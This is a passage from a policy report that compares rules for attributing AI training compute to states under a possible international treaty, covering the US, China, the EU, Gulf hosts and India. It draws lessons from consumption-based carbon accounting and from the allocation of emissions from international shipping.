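The territorial and nationality shares may also diverge. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the lifetime value of an identical 100 MW data centre in ten countries, excluding China. The United States came second to the Emirates, but a one-year delay to American projects would put it fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. If slow permits and grid connections pushed American companies to build more abroad, the territorial rule would give the United States less burden and less authority, while its shares under the chip-ownership and company-nationality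 rules would stay the same.

### China

China's share is modest under every rule, so its preferences depend more on which activities count than on the totals. If attribution is a burden, the chip-ownership rule is probably its best option and the territorial rule its second. Neither rule attributes to China the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, about 5% of the world's compute. The company-nationality rule does, so it is probably China's worst option. The deployment-market rule could rank almost anywhere, depending on whether the treaty counts revenue or users.

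The chip-ownership rule has another attraction if each country has a compute limit, because American companies' data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf would count towards the American limit, even when Chinese developers rented them.

For authority, however, the chip-ownership rule is China's worst choice, because it would give the United States a recognised right to inspect or stop Chinese training on those rented chips. China's best choice is the company-nationality rule, which would confirm its control over Chinese developers wherever they train. The territorial rule comes second because it covers everything inside China but gives host countries authority over Chinese work abroad. The deployment-market rule comes third because it would let China set conditions for foreign models at home but would also help other governments set them for Chinese models abroad.

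The Manus case fits this order. China made Meta give up Manus even though the company had already moved to Singapore. In doing so, China claimed authority based on a broad view of nationality and kept an American parent from taking control. This is only one case, but it suggests that China would strongly resist a rule that put its developers under a foreign government.

The unit of measurement could matter as much to China as the rule. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), published in Taiwan, reports from Epoch's import data that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute. A treaty that counted chips instead of compute would nearly double China's territorial share. That share could also fall under either unit, because the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% of the total since 2022.

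A country's share of chips can also overstate what it can do at a single site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If other Chinese sites are similar in size, China's share of the largest training runs could be smaller than its share of chips.

Distillation is another reason all four rules may understate Chinese progress. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the output of a more capable one, which can produce strong results with less compute. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of doing this to Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to the Atlantic Council. The US Treasury announced an investigation the following month, after speculation that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had used American companies' intellectual property to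 train its Kimi K3 model. A treaty that measured obligations in FLOP would count only the compute that went into the new model, and the original training would still be attributed to whichever state was already responsible for it.

Distillation could distort the deployment-market rule in particular. If a Chinese company distilled Claude through accounts registered in Singapore, millions of exchanges would count as Singaporean use. Counting by revenue would limit the error but not remove it.

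### The European Union

If attribution is a burden, the EU has little to lose under three of the rules. The company-nationality rule is probably best for it, because it has few frontier developers, and the chip-ownership and territorial rules are almost as good. The deployment-market rule is clearly the worst, because the EU's share could be five or more times as large as under the territorial rule.

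The territorial figure may be too high. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the EU below 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025. They also note that all the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe appear to have less combined computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana. That site had about 2.5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Smaller and unreported sites would add to the European figure, but the EU's share could still be well under 5%.

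If attribution confers authority, the EU should strongly prefer the deployment-market rule to the others, and its conduct supports this. The AI Act already applies to any developer that sells a model in Europe. Because the EU has this power without a treaty, it would gain less from the rule than the table implies. The main gain would be cooperation from other governments, such as American help in obtaining records about a model trained in Texas. The EU would be making a poor bargain if it accepted 10 to 25% of the world's burden in return for powers it mostly has already.

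The EU's ideal treaty would give authority to the states where a model is used and leave the burden with the developer's home state. The best treaty for the United States would do the opposite. Both could support dividing authority between the two groups of states, but they would still disagree about who should bear the burden.

European governments also want more data centres, which would increase their burden and their authority under the territorial rule. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share of the world's compute. The suspension of Anthropic's models makes that argument more persuasive, although a data centre in France doesn't by itself give France the right to run an American model.

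The European Commission's plan for AI "gigafactories", large publicly supported computing sites, has moved slowly. It had drawn 76 non-binding expressions of interest by June 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction had not begun a year later. During that period, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, went from its first delivery of Nvidia chips to running about 100,000 of them in six months.

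EU member states would not all rank the rules the same way. France expects to host several very large sites and is home to Mistral, the best-known European developer of large models. Italy has no publicly known major AI chip cluster in operation. If a treaty treated the EU as one party, the EU would have to decide whether Italy should share a burden that came mostly from French data centres.

### The Gulf hosts

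The territorial rule would make the Gulf hosts responsible for American models. If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate UAE, the Emirates would have to report and perhaps restrain it, even though OpenAI's managers and most of its researchers work elsewhere. If attribution is a burden, the company-nationality rule is best for the Gulf, and the chip-ownership rule is probably second. The territorial and deployment-market rules attribute similar shares of AI development to the Gulf today, but the territorial rule will become the worst for it as large sites open.

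The chip-ownership rule would free the Gulf hosts from responsibility for chips that American companies own, such as those in Amazon's planned Saudi capacity, but not for chips that Gulf companies own, which could be numerous. G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE. Alexander describes the wider Abu Dhabi campus as a series of data centres with separate owners and operators, led by G42 and American partners, so the rule would probably divide responsibility for the campus between the UAE and the United States. According to Epoch AI, the state-backed Saudi company Humain plans up to 500 MW of its own capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

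Gulf developers would remain the responsibility of their home states under the company-nationality rule. G42 has developed large language models, and Humain took over ALLaM, an Arabic model that the Saudi data and AI authority began. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi has also trained models, but it isn't a company, so the treaty would need to also cover universities and public bodies. The Gulf models are probably much smaller than the leading American ones, so a treaty with a high compute threshold might leave most of them out.

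Gulf governments also have unusually close links to their developers. A brother of Abu Dhabi's ruler founded G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. State ownership alone doesn't make a company's conduct attributable to the state under the International Law Commission's articles. But a Gulf government would find it harder than the United States would to argue that its leading developer was an independent private company.

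Gulf investment abroad could make the Emirates and Kuwait responsible for part of the training inside the United States, under a variant rule that attributed models to the data centre's operator and looked through to its investors. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that G42 formed with the sovereign investor Mubadala, and the Kuwait Investment Authority were part of a group that bought the American data-centre operator Aligned in October 2025. Aligned has about 5 GW of capacity, as much as the planned Abu Dhabi campus. The chip-ownership rule would change little, because tenants probably own most of the chips in Aligned's buildings.

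If attribution means authority, the Gulf states would prefer the territorial rule, then the chip-ownership rule. The company-nationality and deployment-market rules offer them little, since they have few frontier developers and a small market. But they may not be able to use territorial authority freely. Soliman (2026) argues in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* that American export standards keep the growth of AI on American infrastructure and security protocols. If the UAE stopped a training run that Washington supported, the United States could delay the next shipment of chips.

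The Gulf hosts might accept this if it brought them more compute. The Middle East Institute proposes a formal agreement in which the Gulf supplies energy and capital and the United States guarantees access to chips. Such an agreement could also settle who inspects American developers in the region. Alexander notes that the Gulf states have no common AI policy and may compete with one another, so a developer that disliked one state's terms might get better ones from a neighboring state.

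### India and other importing states

India's share is under 2% under each of the first three rules and about 6% under the deployment-market rule. If attribution is a burden, India should prefer the company-nationality or chip-ownership rule, then the territorial rule, and the deployment-market rule last. A revenue key would lower its deployment-market share, because Indian users probably pay less than users in rich countries.

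If attribution confers authority, the deployment-market rule is India's first choice, because the other rules would leave it with almost no recognised say over models that its people use on a very large scale. However, the low revenue from Indian users would limit India's influence over developers.

India is also becoming a host. Epoch AI lists the Indian conglomerate Reliance's planned 1 GW site in Jamnagar, with about 450,000 Nvidia chips expected in 2027. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, India would rise from fifth to second among the ten countries if it could build a year faster. Building there can be slow. The data-centre company Colt began operating a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

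If the Reliance site trains frontier models, the territorial and chip-ownership rules will both give India more authority, because an Indian company would own the chips on Indian soil. India's ranking of the rules for authority might then depend on whether it expected more influence from its data centres or its users. The choice would still be fairly easy for burden, because even India's announced capacity would give it a smaller share than its present use would.

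South Korea is among the largest users of Claude, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no publicly known major AI chip cluster operating there. Developers have announced a 3 GW site in the country. If they build it, South Korea could go from almost no territorial share to one comparable with the Emirates'. Typical projects in South Korea take about 40 months from approval to operation.

Smaller importing states have less to gain. A country with 0.1% of world use would bear a negligible burden under the deployment-market rule, but its market authority would be worth little unless it set common conditions with other countries, as EU members do.

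### The table in 2030

New data centres would mainly change the territorial column. The next table compares today's shares with two projections. The first, from Europe 2031, measures electrical power, with the Gulf and Indian figures calculated from announced projects. The second uses data on individual AI clusters in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), which leaves out China's plans.

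| Territorial share (%) | Latest figure | Forecast for 2031, by power | Announced clusters by end of 2030, without China |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | just under 70 | 54 |
| China | 10 | 15 | not included |
| EU | under 5 | about 5, including Norway and the UK | 3 |
| Gulf hosts | under 2 | 2–3 | about 32 |
| India | under 2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |

The two views differ on the Gulf by a factor of more than ten, and most of the difference comes from one project. Epoch AI's list of clusters gives the full 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus a capacity of 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls this a very rough estimate, based on the campus's power and completion date. The campus alone makes up about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's total for 2030.

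The American total appears to include a rumoured Meta campus of the same size, which Epoch considers unlikely. Removing both campuses would reduce the Gulf's share to about 13% and raise the American share to 58% and the EU's to 7%. These percentages are still a poor forecast because the list covers only 10 to 20% of existing world capacity, and a few very large announcements can outweigh many ordinary, unlisted data centres.

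The forecast by power is more plausible for the Gulf because it compares the planned sites with estimated world capacity. The Middle East Institute is more optimistic, suggesting that the six Gulf monarchies could take 5 to 10% of new AI chips over the next decade if the United States approves the exports. It made that estimate before the Iran war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a long war that caused a year's delay and raised building and insurance costs would move the Emirates from first to sixth in their ranking of places to build.

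China's 15% also needs correcting, because it is a share of power. If Chinese-owned chips stayed as inefficient as they are now, 15% of the world's power would provide only 6 or 7% of its compute. A treaty based on FLOP could therefore give China a smaller territorial share in 2031 than it has now, even though it is building rapidly.

Europe's position depends more on policy. Europe 2031 also describes a scenario in which Europe triples its share to 15% by 2031, taking about 9 points from the United States and 1.5 from China. The EU would then have substantial authority under the territorial rule as well as the deployment-market rule. But American companies might own many of the new chips, so the EU's share under the chip-ownership rule could rise much less.

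France could account for most of the EU's increase. Four planned French sites make up nearly 90% of the EU's total for 2030 in the Federal Reserve's data. The largest is a 1 GW campus for Mistral with investment from the Emirates. Epoch AI estimates the campus's capacity in 2028 at about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. That would make Mistral a much larger developer, but American companies are growing so quickly that the EU's share under the company-nationality rule might still be only a few percent.

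The Gulf's figure in the chip-ownership column would change less than its figure in the territorial column. If Gulf companies owned half of the region's planned 8 to 10 GW, they would have little more than 1% of the world's capacity in 2031. The Gulf's figure in the deployment-market column would not change unless people there also used AI more.

The expected growth gives states a reason to care when their shares are calculated. If the treaty fixed territorial shares in 2026, France and the Emirates could open their largest sites without taking on a larger share of the burden, and the United States would keep a share that might be too high by 2031. If attribution brought authority rather than a burden, France and the Emirates would want the shares recalculated every year.

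## What the carbon dispute shows

Governments have argued for years over a similar attribution question in climate policy. If a steel mill in China makes beams for a building in France, the emissions could be attributed to China, where the mill released them, or to France, where the beams are used. The first option resembles the territorial rule and the second the deployment-market rule. Officials or state scientists in China and India, which export more emissions than they import, have spoken in favour of attributing emissions to the country that consumes the goods, but both governments oppose the European law that comes closest to doing so.

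### Two ways to count the same emissions

Production-based accounting counts emissions in the country that releases them, and is the basis of national totals under the UN climate treaties. Consumption-based accounting counts them in the country that finally consumes the goods and services they went into. Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026) relates the two with a simple identity:

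consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions − emissions embodied in exports + emissions embodied in imports

A product's embodied emissions are all those released in making it, including the emissions from its materials and electricity. *Beyond the Border* (Oger, 2026) reports that the EU released 3.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases on its own territory in 2023. About 0.7 billion tonnes of that were embodied in exports, and the EU's imports embodied 1.4 billion tonnes released in other countries. Subtracting the exports and adding the imports gives a consumption-based total of about 4.0 billion tonnes, 21% more than the territorial one.

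One country's exports are another's imports, so both methods should give the same world total. As in the allocation formula, changing the method only reassigns emissions between countries. Global Trade Review's *More than 20% of global emissions linked to international trade, data shows* reports that over a fifth of the world's emissions come from making things for consumers in another country, so a large amount could be reassigned.

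Estimating the emissions from producing traded goods is difficult because materials and parts may cross several borders before anyone buys the finished product. Researchers use input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry, at home and abroad.

A two-country example with invented numbers shows the method. Country A makes metal goods and country B makes cars. Each dollar of metal goods takes 20 cents of other metal goods to produce, and each dollar of cars takes 20 cents of metal goods from A. A's factories release 2 kg of CO₂ per dollar of output, and B's release 0.4 kg.

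When a household buys a dollar of metal goods, A has to produce that dollar's worth, plus 20 cents of metal goods to make it, plus 4 cents to make those, and so on. The total is $1.25 of output, which releases 2.5 kg of CO₂. By the same reasoning, a dollar of cars requires 25 cents of A's output, which releases 0.5 kg in A, and the car factory releases another 0.4 kg in B.

With hundreds of industries, researchers do all these sums at once:

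x = (I − M)⁻¹ y

Here y is what final consumers buy, M is the table of inputs each industry needs per dollar of output, I is the identity matrix, and x is the total output each industry must produce. Multiplying each industry's output by its emissions per dollar gives the emissions from producing what consumers buy.

Suppose households in A buy $40 billion of metal goods and $20 billion of cars, and households in B buy $40 billion of metal goods and $80 billion of cars.

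| Million tonnes of CO₂ | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial emissions | 250 | 40 |
| Minus emissions embodied in exports | 140 | 8 |
| Plus emissions embodied in imports | 8 | 140 |
| Consumption-based emissions | 118 | 172 |

Both methods give a world total of 290 million tonnes, but A's share is 86% by production and 41% by consumption. The 140 million tonnes in A's exports include 40 million from metal that reached B's households in cars. Another 10 million come from metal that A sold to B's car makers and that returned to A's households in cars, so the consumption method still attributes them to A.

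### The effect on the four largest emitters

Each year's Global Carbon Budget, the standard scientific account of CO₂ sources and sinks, counts national emissions both by territory and by consumption. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) plots both measures for the United States, China, India and the EU. The table below combines territorial shares from the 2026 edition, as reported in CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), with an older comparison of both measures from Yeo's *India hints at new focus on consumption based emissions*. The EU included Britain in 2012, so part of the fall in its share since then comes from Britain leaving.

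| Share of world CO₂ emissions (%) | Territorial, 2026 | Territorial, 2012 | Consumption-based, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32 | 26 | 22 |
| United States | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| India | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| EU | 6 | 12 | 15 |

Counting emissions by consumption lowered China's share by four percentage points, raised the EU's by three, and left the order of the four unchanged. Oger's figures for 2023, which cover all greenhouse gases, show a similar pattern. China's consumption-based total was 9% below its territorial total, and the American total was 17% above. India had the third-largest consumption-based total, slightly ahead of the EU.

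China is the world's largest exporter and importer of emissions. It exports roughly 3 billion tonnes, about 27% of all traded emissions, and imports 1.6 billion tonnes, slightly more than the United States. Counting emissions by consumption therefore lowers China's total by about 1.4 billion tonnes. That is more than Japan emits, but small compared with the 14.1 billion tonnes still attributed to China.

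### How official the support was

China's clearest official statement came in March 2009, nine months before the Copenhagen climate conference. Its negotiator Li Gao said in Washington that 15 to 25% of China's emissions came from making goods for export, and that the consumers of those goods should take responsibility for the emissions. At the time, China faced pressure to accept emissions limits just as its exports had made it the world's largest emitter.

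The argument returned in May 2024 in a report by researchers from several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and from Tsinghua University. According to *Scientists call for using consumption-based accounting of carbon emissions to increase fairness* (2024), the academy's summary of the report, the gap between China's territorial and consumption-based emissions grew from 0.7 billion tonnes in 1990 to 1.8 billion in 2019. The researchers calculated that in 2021 China bore a net 250 million tonnes of emissions for other countries through trade in solar panels and 100 million through trade in steel. Solar panels are a good example for China's case because they reduce emissions in the countries that install them, while the emissions from making them count toward China's total.

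The academy is a state institution, and the state broadcaster CGTN publicised the report in *Chinese scientists advocate for fair carbon accounting based on consumption* (2024). But both presented it as the work of scientists, not as government policy. Wei Wei, one of the report's lead authors, spoke of dividing responsibility fairly between producers and customers, which is milder than Li's claim that consumers should take all of it. China's current climate pledge, to cut emissions 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035, uses territorial emissions.

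India's support was briefer and vaguer. In November 2014, days after the United States and China jointly announced new emissions targets, India's environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, said that at the coming UN conference in Lima, India would talk about "not only per-capita emission, but also per-capita consumption". Yeo read this as a possible call for consumption-based accounting. Javadekar may just as well have meant that people in rich countries consume too much, which is a different and much older Indian argument.

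At the time, other negotiators doubted that India was serious. The announcement had left India without China's dependable support against binding cuts. Franz Perrez, Switzerland's head negotiator, told Yeo that the idea could be a "stalling tactic". Perrez pointed out that the idea would directly affect trade, and that India would probably resist a carbon-based approach to trade in other forums.

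India also had better arguments. It has usually pointed to its low emissions per person and to rich countries' emissions since industrialisation. In 2012, counting by consumption lowered India's share of world emissions by only one percentage point. Consumption-based CO₂ emissions per person were 1.5 tonnes in India, compared with 5.8 in China and 18 in the United States. Dividing by population therefore helped India far more than counting by consumption, and it also set India apart from China. India's 2015 pledge for the Paris Agreement encouraged sustainable ways of living, but its main numerical target was for emissions per unit of India's own GDP.

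Neither country appears to have turned the idea into a formal negotiating demand. China had the most to gain, but it raised the idea only through a negotiator's remarks and a scientific report. Ruth Wood, a researcher at the Tyndall Centre, suggested to Yeo that emerging economies haven't pressed harder partly because the trade that adds to their emissions also brings them income. If importing countries were held responsible for the emissions from making Chinese steel, they might buy less of it.

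### Why national totals stayed territorial

Territorial emissions are much easier to calculate than consumption-based emissions. *Historical Evolution of Global Inequality in Carbon Emissions and Footprints* (2020) explains that countries keep good statistics on the fossil fuels they burn, and that the carbon content of each fuel is accurately known. Consumption-based totals need detailed trade data and an estimate of emissions per dollar for every industry in every trading country. Our World in Data notes that such data are too poor for the years before 1990 and still missing for some countries, though those countries account for only about 3% of the world total.

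The results can also be inconsistent. In the Chinese researchers' figures for 2019, territorial emissions exceeded consumption-based emissions by 4.17 billion tonnes in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Inside the OECD, consumption-based emissions were higher by 1.42 billion tonnes. Every country is either inside the OECD or outside it, so the two gaps should be about equal, but they differ by 2.75 billion tonnes, which is more than China's entire gap. Missing countries or differences in the underlying data might explain the mismatch, but a treaty could hardly set binding limits with an error of that size.

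Poor data might improve with time, but importing countries would still lack control over foreign factories. The British climate minister Greg Barker made this argument to a parliamentary inquiry in 2012. He said Britain could cut its domestic emissions by investing in renewable power and efficiency. But it could reduce the emissions it caused in China only by consuming less, because cleaning up Chinese factories was a matter for the Chinese government.

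In the invented example, a state that controls and pays for a cut in emissions would get less than half the credit under a consumption-based limit. Suppose A spends heavily on cleaner factories and halves its emissions per dollar. Its territorial emissions fall by 125 million tonnes, from 250 million to 125 million, but its consumption-based emissions fall by only 55 million, from 118 million to 63 million. The other 70 million tonnes of the reduction are credited to B, which did nothing. B could offer to help pay, but a treaty would have to arrange that separately.

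Importers also had a reason to refuse consumption-based accounting, since it could turn a reported fall in emissions into a rise. Between 1990 and 2008, according to research that Yeo cites, Britain's territorial emissions fell by 19% while its consumption-based emissions rose by 20%. Barker told the inquiry that a global treaty based on consumption would be "well nigh impossible to negotiate", but the committee concluded that Britain was contributing to a net increase in global emissions.

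The academics Timmons Roberts and Marco Grasso disagreed with Barker about the politics. They argued that dividing the world's remaining emissions by consumption could ease the conflict between rich and poor countries and lead to a fairer agreement that was still achievable. Negotiators have not tested this. The territorial method was already in use, and few governments wanted to reconsider it with a year left before the Paris conference.

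Even sympathetic importing countries have found it hard to act on emissions abroad. Sweden has had a national goal of not exporting its environmental problems for two decades, but 60% of its consumption-based emissions still occur in other countries. Oger wants EU governments to monitor their consumption-based emissions and set a general direction for them. She also wants the planned Circular Economy Act to include a binding target for reducing the EU's material or consumption footprint. These measures would only supplement the EU's binding territorial targets.

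### The EU's border carbon charge

Consumption has returned to climate policy through a charge on imports. Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imported cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions released in making the goods, at a price linked to the EU's own carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The charge starts low and rises as the EU withdraws the free permits it has given its own producers. The European Commission has proposed extending the charge to more products from 2028.

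Suppose the EU's carbon price is €80 a tonne, and an Indian mill emits 2 tonnes of CO₂ per tonne of steel and has already paid €10 per tonne of CO₂ in India. Once the free permits are gone, the importer will owe €140 per tonne of steel. The importer may raise its prices in Europe or pay the mill less, so European customers and Indian producers will probably share the cost.

Under consumption-based accounting, those 2 tonnes would move from India's total to the EU's. The border charge leaves them in India's total, so India still has to deal with them under its own climate pledge. In the terms used for AI attribution, India keeps the burden as the exporter. The EU gains authority as the importer, because it decides how mills must measure the emissions, sets the price and keeps the money.

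China and India both oppose the charge. They have objected to it alongside Brazil and South Africa at the UN climate talks, calling it a unilateral trade measure, and have also raised it at the World Trade Organization. Their opposition is consistent with their earlier support for counting emissions by consumption. China wanted importers to take responsibility for some of its emissions, but it did not want them to set conditions for Chinese factories.

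The European negotiator Artur Runge-Metzger had anticipated the problem in 2009. Responding to Li Gao, he said that if importers had to handle these emissions, they would also want the legal power to limit them, and he doubted that China would agree. His reply was partly a debating point, but it was fair, because a government that has to meet a limit will want some control over whatever counts against it.

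The border charge still lets exporting governments keep some authority. The EU deducts a carbon price paid abroad from the charge, so India can collect the money itself by charging its own mills more. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, though it also had domestic reasons.

### The roles reversed in AI

The United States produces most AI services and sells them to the rest of the world, roughly as China did with manufactured goods. India buys AI services as Britain bought Chinese goods. The next table shows by how many percentage points each party's share changes when a rule counts use instead of location. The AI figures compare the deployment-market rule with the territorial rule and are much rougher than the carbon figures.

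| Change in share (percentage points) | Carbon, 2012 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +1 | −50 |
| China | −4 | −5 to +10 |
| EU | +3 | +5 or more |
| India | −1 | +4 to +6 |

If governments considered only their burden, the United States and India would each take the opposite side on AI from the one that suits them on carbon. The United States would favour counting by use and could borrow Li Gao's argument, since American data centres train models for customers all over the world. India would oppose counting by use and could borrow Greg Barker's argument, since it can't change how an American company trains a model and could reduce its share only by using AI less. The EU is an importer in both disputes, so its interest doesn't change.

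The United States also has a much stronger interest in which rule is used than China had. Counting carbon by consumption reduced China's 2012 share by about a seventh, whereas counting AI by use would reduce the American share by more than two thirds.

No government has yet taken a formal position on how to attribute AI development, and the carbon dispute gives reason to expect that states won't always push for the rule that favors them. China's interest in counting emissions by consumption never became a formal demand, perhaps because China didn't want to discourage its customers. The United States would have a similar worry. If use of an American model counted against India's compute limit, India might encourage its companies to switch to a model that took less compute to train, possibly a Chinese one.

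American officials would probably also distinguish sharing a burden from sharing authority, as China did. Like the border charge, the EU AI Act sets conditions for selling in Europe, some of which concern how a company made its product elsewhere, but still attributes the training to the exporting country. The United States has already disputed whether other EU digital rules should cover American providers of language models. It could reasonably want users to share the burden of a treaty and still object if their governments claimed authority over training in Texas.

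India's position depends on what counts as consumption. The deployment-market rule counts use where the user is, but carbon accountants follow a product to its final buyer. In the earlier example of software written in Bangalore for a German bank, the input–output method would treat the AI as an input, like the metal in B's cars, and attribute it to the countries where the bank's customers live. If half of India's software tasks on Claude.ai were for foreign clients, following them to the final buyer would lower India's share from 5.8% to about 4.5%. India might oppose counting by use and then, if it lost, argue for counting by final consumption, as Javadekar appeared to suggest in 2014. Counting by final consumption would require trade data on AI services that nobody collects.

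China both exports and imports AI. A country that did neither would have the same share whether a treaty counted location or use, because both trade terms in the identity would be zero. China is closer to this than the other parties, since its people mostly use Chinese models and the leading American services are largely unavailable there. But Chinese developers publish models that people download around the world, so China exports AI but earns little revenue from it. They also rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, so China imports some of the computation behind its own services. Counting by use would shift responsibility for the published models to other countries and responsibility for the rented computation to China. Which effect is larger depends on how the treaty measures downloads, so China has less reason than the United States to favour either rule in advance.

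### Where the comparison breaks down

This kind of accounting suits emissions because they usually rise with output. If B's households buy fewer metal goods, A's factories produce less and emit less. But a model's training compute stays the same no matter how many customers the model serves.

Carbon accountants face a similar problem with factories and machines, which also serve many later customers. They usually treat construction as investment and attribute its emissions to the country that invests, not to those that later buy the factory's products. National accounts also treat spending on software and research as investment. Applying the carbon method strictly would therefore attribute most of a model's training to the United States, and only the compute that runs the model for foreign users to other countries. If other developers resemble OpenAI, which uses about half its compute for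 research and development, about half of the American total would still be attributed to the United States, which would gain much less from counting by consumption than the table suggests.

Researchers can instead spread an investment over the products it later helps to make, which would give a result closer to the deployment-market rule. They then have to estimate how long the investment will last, which is difficult for a steel mill and harder for a model that its developer may replace within months. The treaty would have to correct each country's share after the model was withdrawn, when the obligation to restrain or inspect its training no longer had any purpose.

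Carbon emissions are also easier to add up than training compute. A tonne of CO₂ has the same effect on the climate wherever it is released, so ten factories that each emit a million tonnes do as much harm as one that emits ten million. But ten models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP each could be much less dangerous than one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Moving tonnes between national accounts therefore preserves the information that matters for the climate, whereas a treaty that divides a large model among fifty countries would obscure the fact that someone has trained a very capable system.

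Carbon and AI also differ in the data available. Territorial carbon accounting could use reliable fuel statistics, but no government publishes comparable statistics on AI training. However, AI developers have direct records of who uses their commercial services, so they know more about their users than steelmakers know about the eventual owners of their steel. Counting AI by use could therefore be easier than counting emissions by consumption, at least when the service runs on the developer's own systems and the customer is the final user.

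Some AI harms also depend little on how much AI is used. Climate damage grows with total emissions, so a country's consumption is a reasonable measure of its contribution, even though the damage falls largely on people who didn't consume the goods. But a country with 0.1% of the world's AI use could be home to the one group that uses a model to design a weapon. Thieves could also steal a model's weights, or its developer could lose control of it during testing, before its release, when no country has any share of its use.

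## What earlier treaties chose when activity crossed borders

Counting carbon emissions by territory works because most come from fixed sites such as factories and power stations. Ships and aircraft release much of theirs over the high seas, so climate negotiators looked for a different rule but never agreed on one. Governments combined several rules in treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They ranked countries' competing claims to tax for the global minimum tax on companies.

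### Fuel for international ships and aircraft

A cargo ship can be linked to even more countries than an AI model. In a note for the climate convention's technical body, the convention's secretariat described ships owned by a company in one country, registered in a second, operated by a firm in a third, and crewed through an agency in a fourth (UNFCCC 1996). The note listed eight ways to allocate the emissions. The table gives the shipping version of these options, with the closest AI rule where there is one.

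| Option | Closest AI rule | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No allocation | None | Leaves open who is finally responsible |
| In proportion to each country's other emissions | None | Distorts the totals of some countries, such as landlocked ones |
| Country that sells the fuel | Territorial, loosely | Ships can refuel elsewhere |
| Country of the shipping company, the ship's registration or its operator | Company-nationality or chip-ownership | These countries may gain little from the ship or have little control over it |
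| Country the ship leaves or reaches | Deployment-market, loosely | Complex for ships that make many short stops |
| Country the cargo or passengers leave or reach | Deployment-market | No system for collecting the data |
| Country of the cargo's owner or the passenger's origin | Deployment-market | Cargo can change hands during the voyage |
| Country in whose waters the ship is | Territorial | Misses emissions in international waters |

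The secretariat considered the last four less practical because of their data needs or incomplete coverage. The choice among the others would have made a large difference to some countries. Greek companies owned 14.8% of the world's cargo fleet by tonnage in 1992, but Greece sold only 2.9% of the fuel oil that international ships bought in 1993. The Netherlands sold 12.3% of that fuel oil but was not among the 19 leading ship-owning countries. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* points out a similar problem in aviation, where counting by fuel sales would burden countries with large hub airports.

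Data on fuel sales were the easiest to collect, but shipowners could easily avoid a rule based on where fuel was sold. Fuel could make up more than half of a ship's operating costs, so owners already looked for the cheapest port. Singapore, which sold about a tenth of the fuel oil, had not yet joined the climate convention. Of the nationality options for shipping, the secretariat thought that only the shipping company's home state might give governments the means and incentive to cut emissions. It expected national action to have limited effect even under that option.

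Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol could not agree on any of the options for assigning emissions from international aviation and shipping to countries, according to the consultancy CE Delft (2021). They also disagreed about whether to treat all ships alike, as shipping rules traditionally do, or to expect more of rich countries than of poor ones, as the climate convention does. The protocol, adopted in 1997, instead told developed countries to limit these emissions through the UN's aviation and shipping agencies. Under the inventory guidelines that UNFCCC (1999) describes, countries report the emissions separately and leave them out of their national totals. More than a decade later, the convention's technical body was still receiving the agencies' reports, noting them and asking for more.

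The International Maritime Organization (IMO) approved a draft carbon pricing plan for ships in April 2025. It would have set limits on a ship's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used, and ships that exceeded them would have had to buy "remedial units". The money would have gone to a fund to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner. The plan avoids the attribution question by putting the duty on the ship. Under the existing treaty on ship pollution, the country of registration certifies a ship and the countries it visits can inspect it in port, so no government has to add the ship's emissions to its own total.

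The plan still has no legal force. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked its adoption in October 2025, although most countries, including China and the EU's members, support it, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The IMO's latest meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote, but it approved a weaker outline as the basis for talks in April. The outline leaves the new emissions limits undecided and would let shipping companies that miss a limit invest in clean projects, possibly at a profit.

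Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the new shipping emissions rules would take effect in 2029 and ships would have to comply from 2030. Mandatory pricing remains the main dispute, and the United States has proposed voluntary rewards instead. Some delegations go further and argue that the pollution treaty doesn't allow compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

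Leaving these emissions unallocated has benefited both ship-owning countries and fuel-selling ones, because neither has to count them against a national target. Countries vulnerable to climate change lose, and one of them, Tuvalu, has talked of taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

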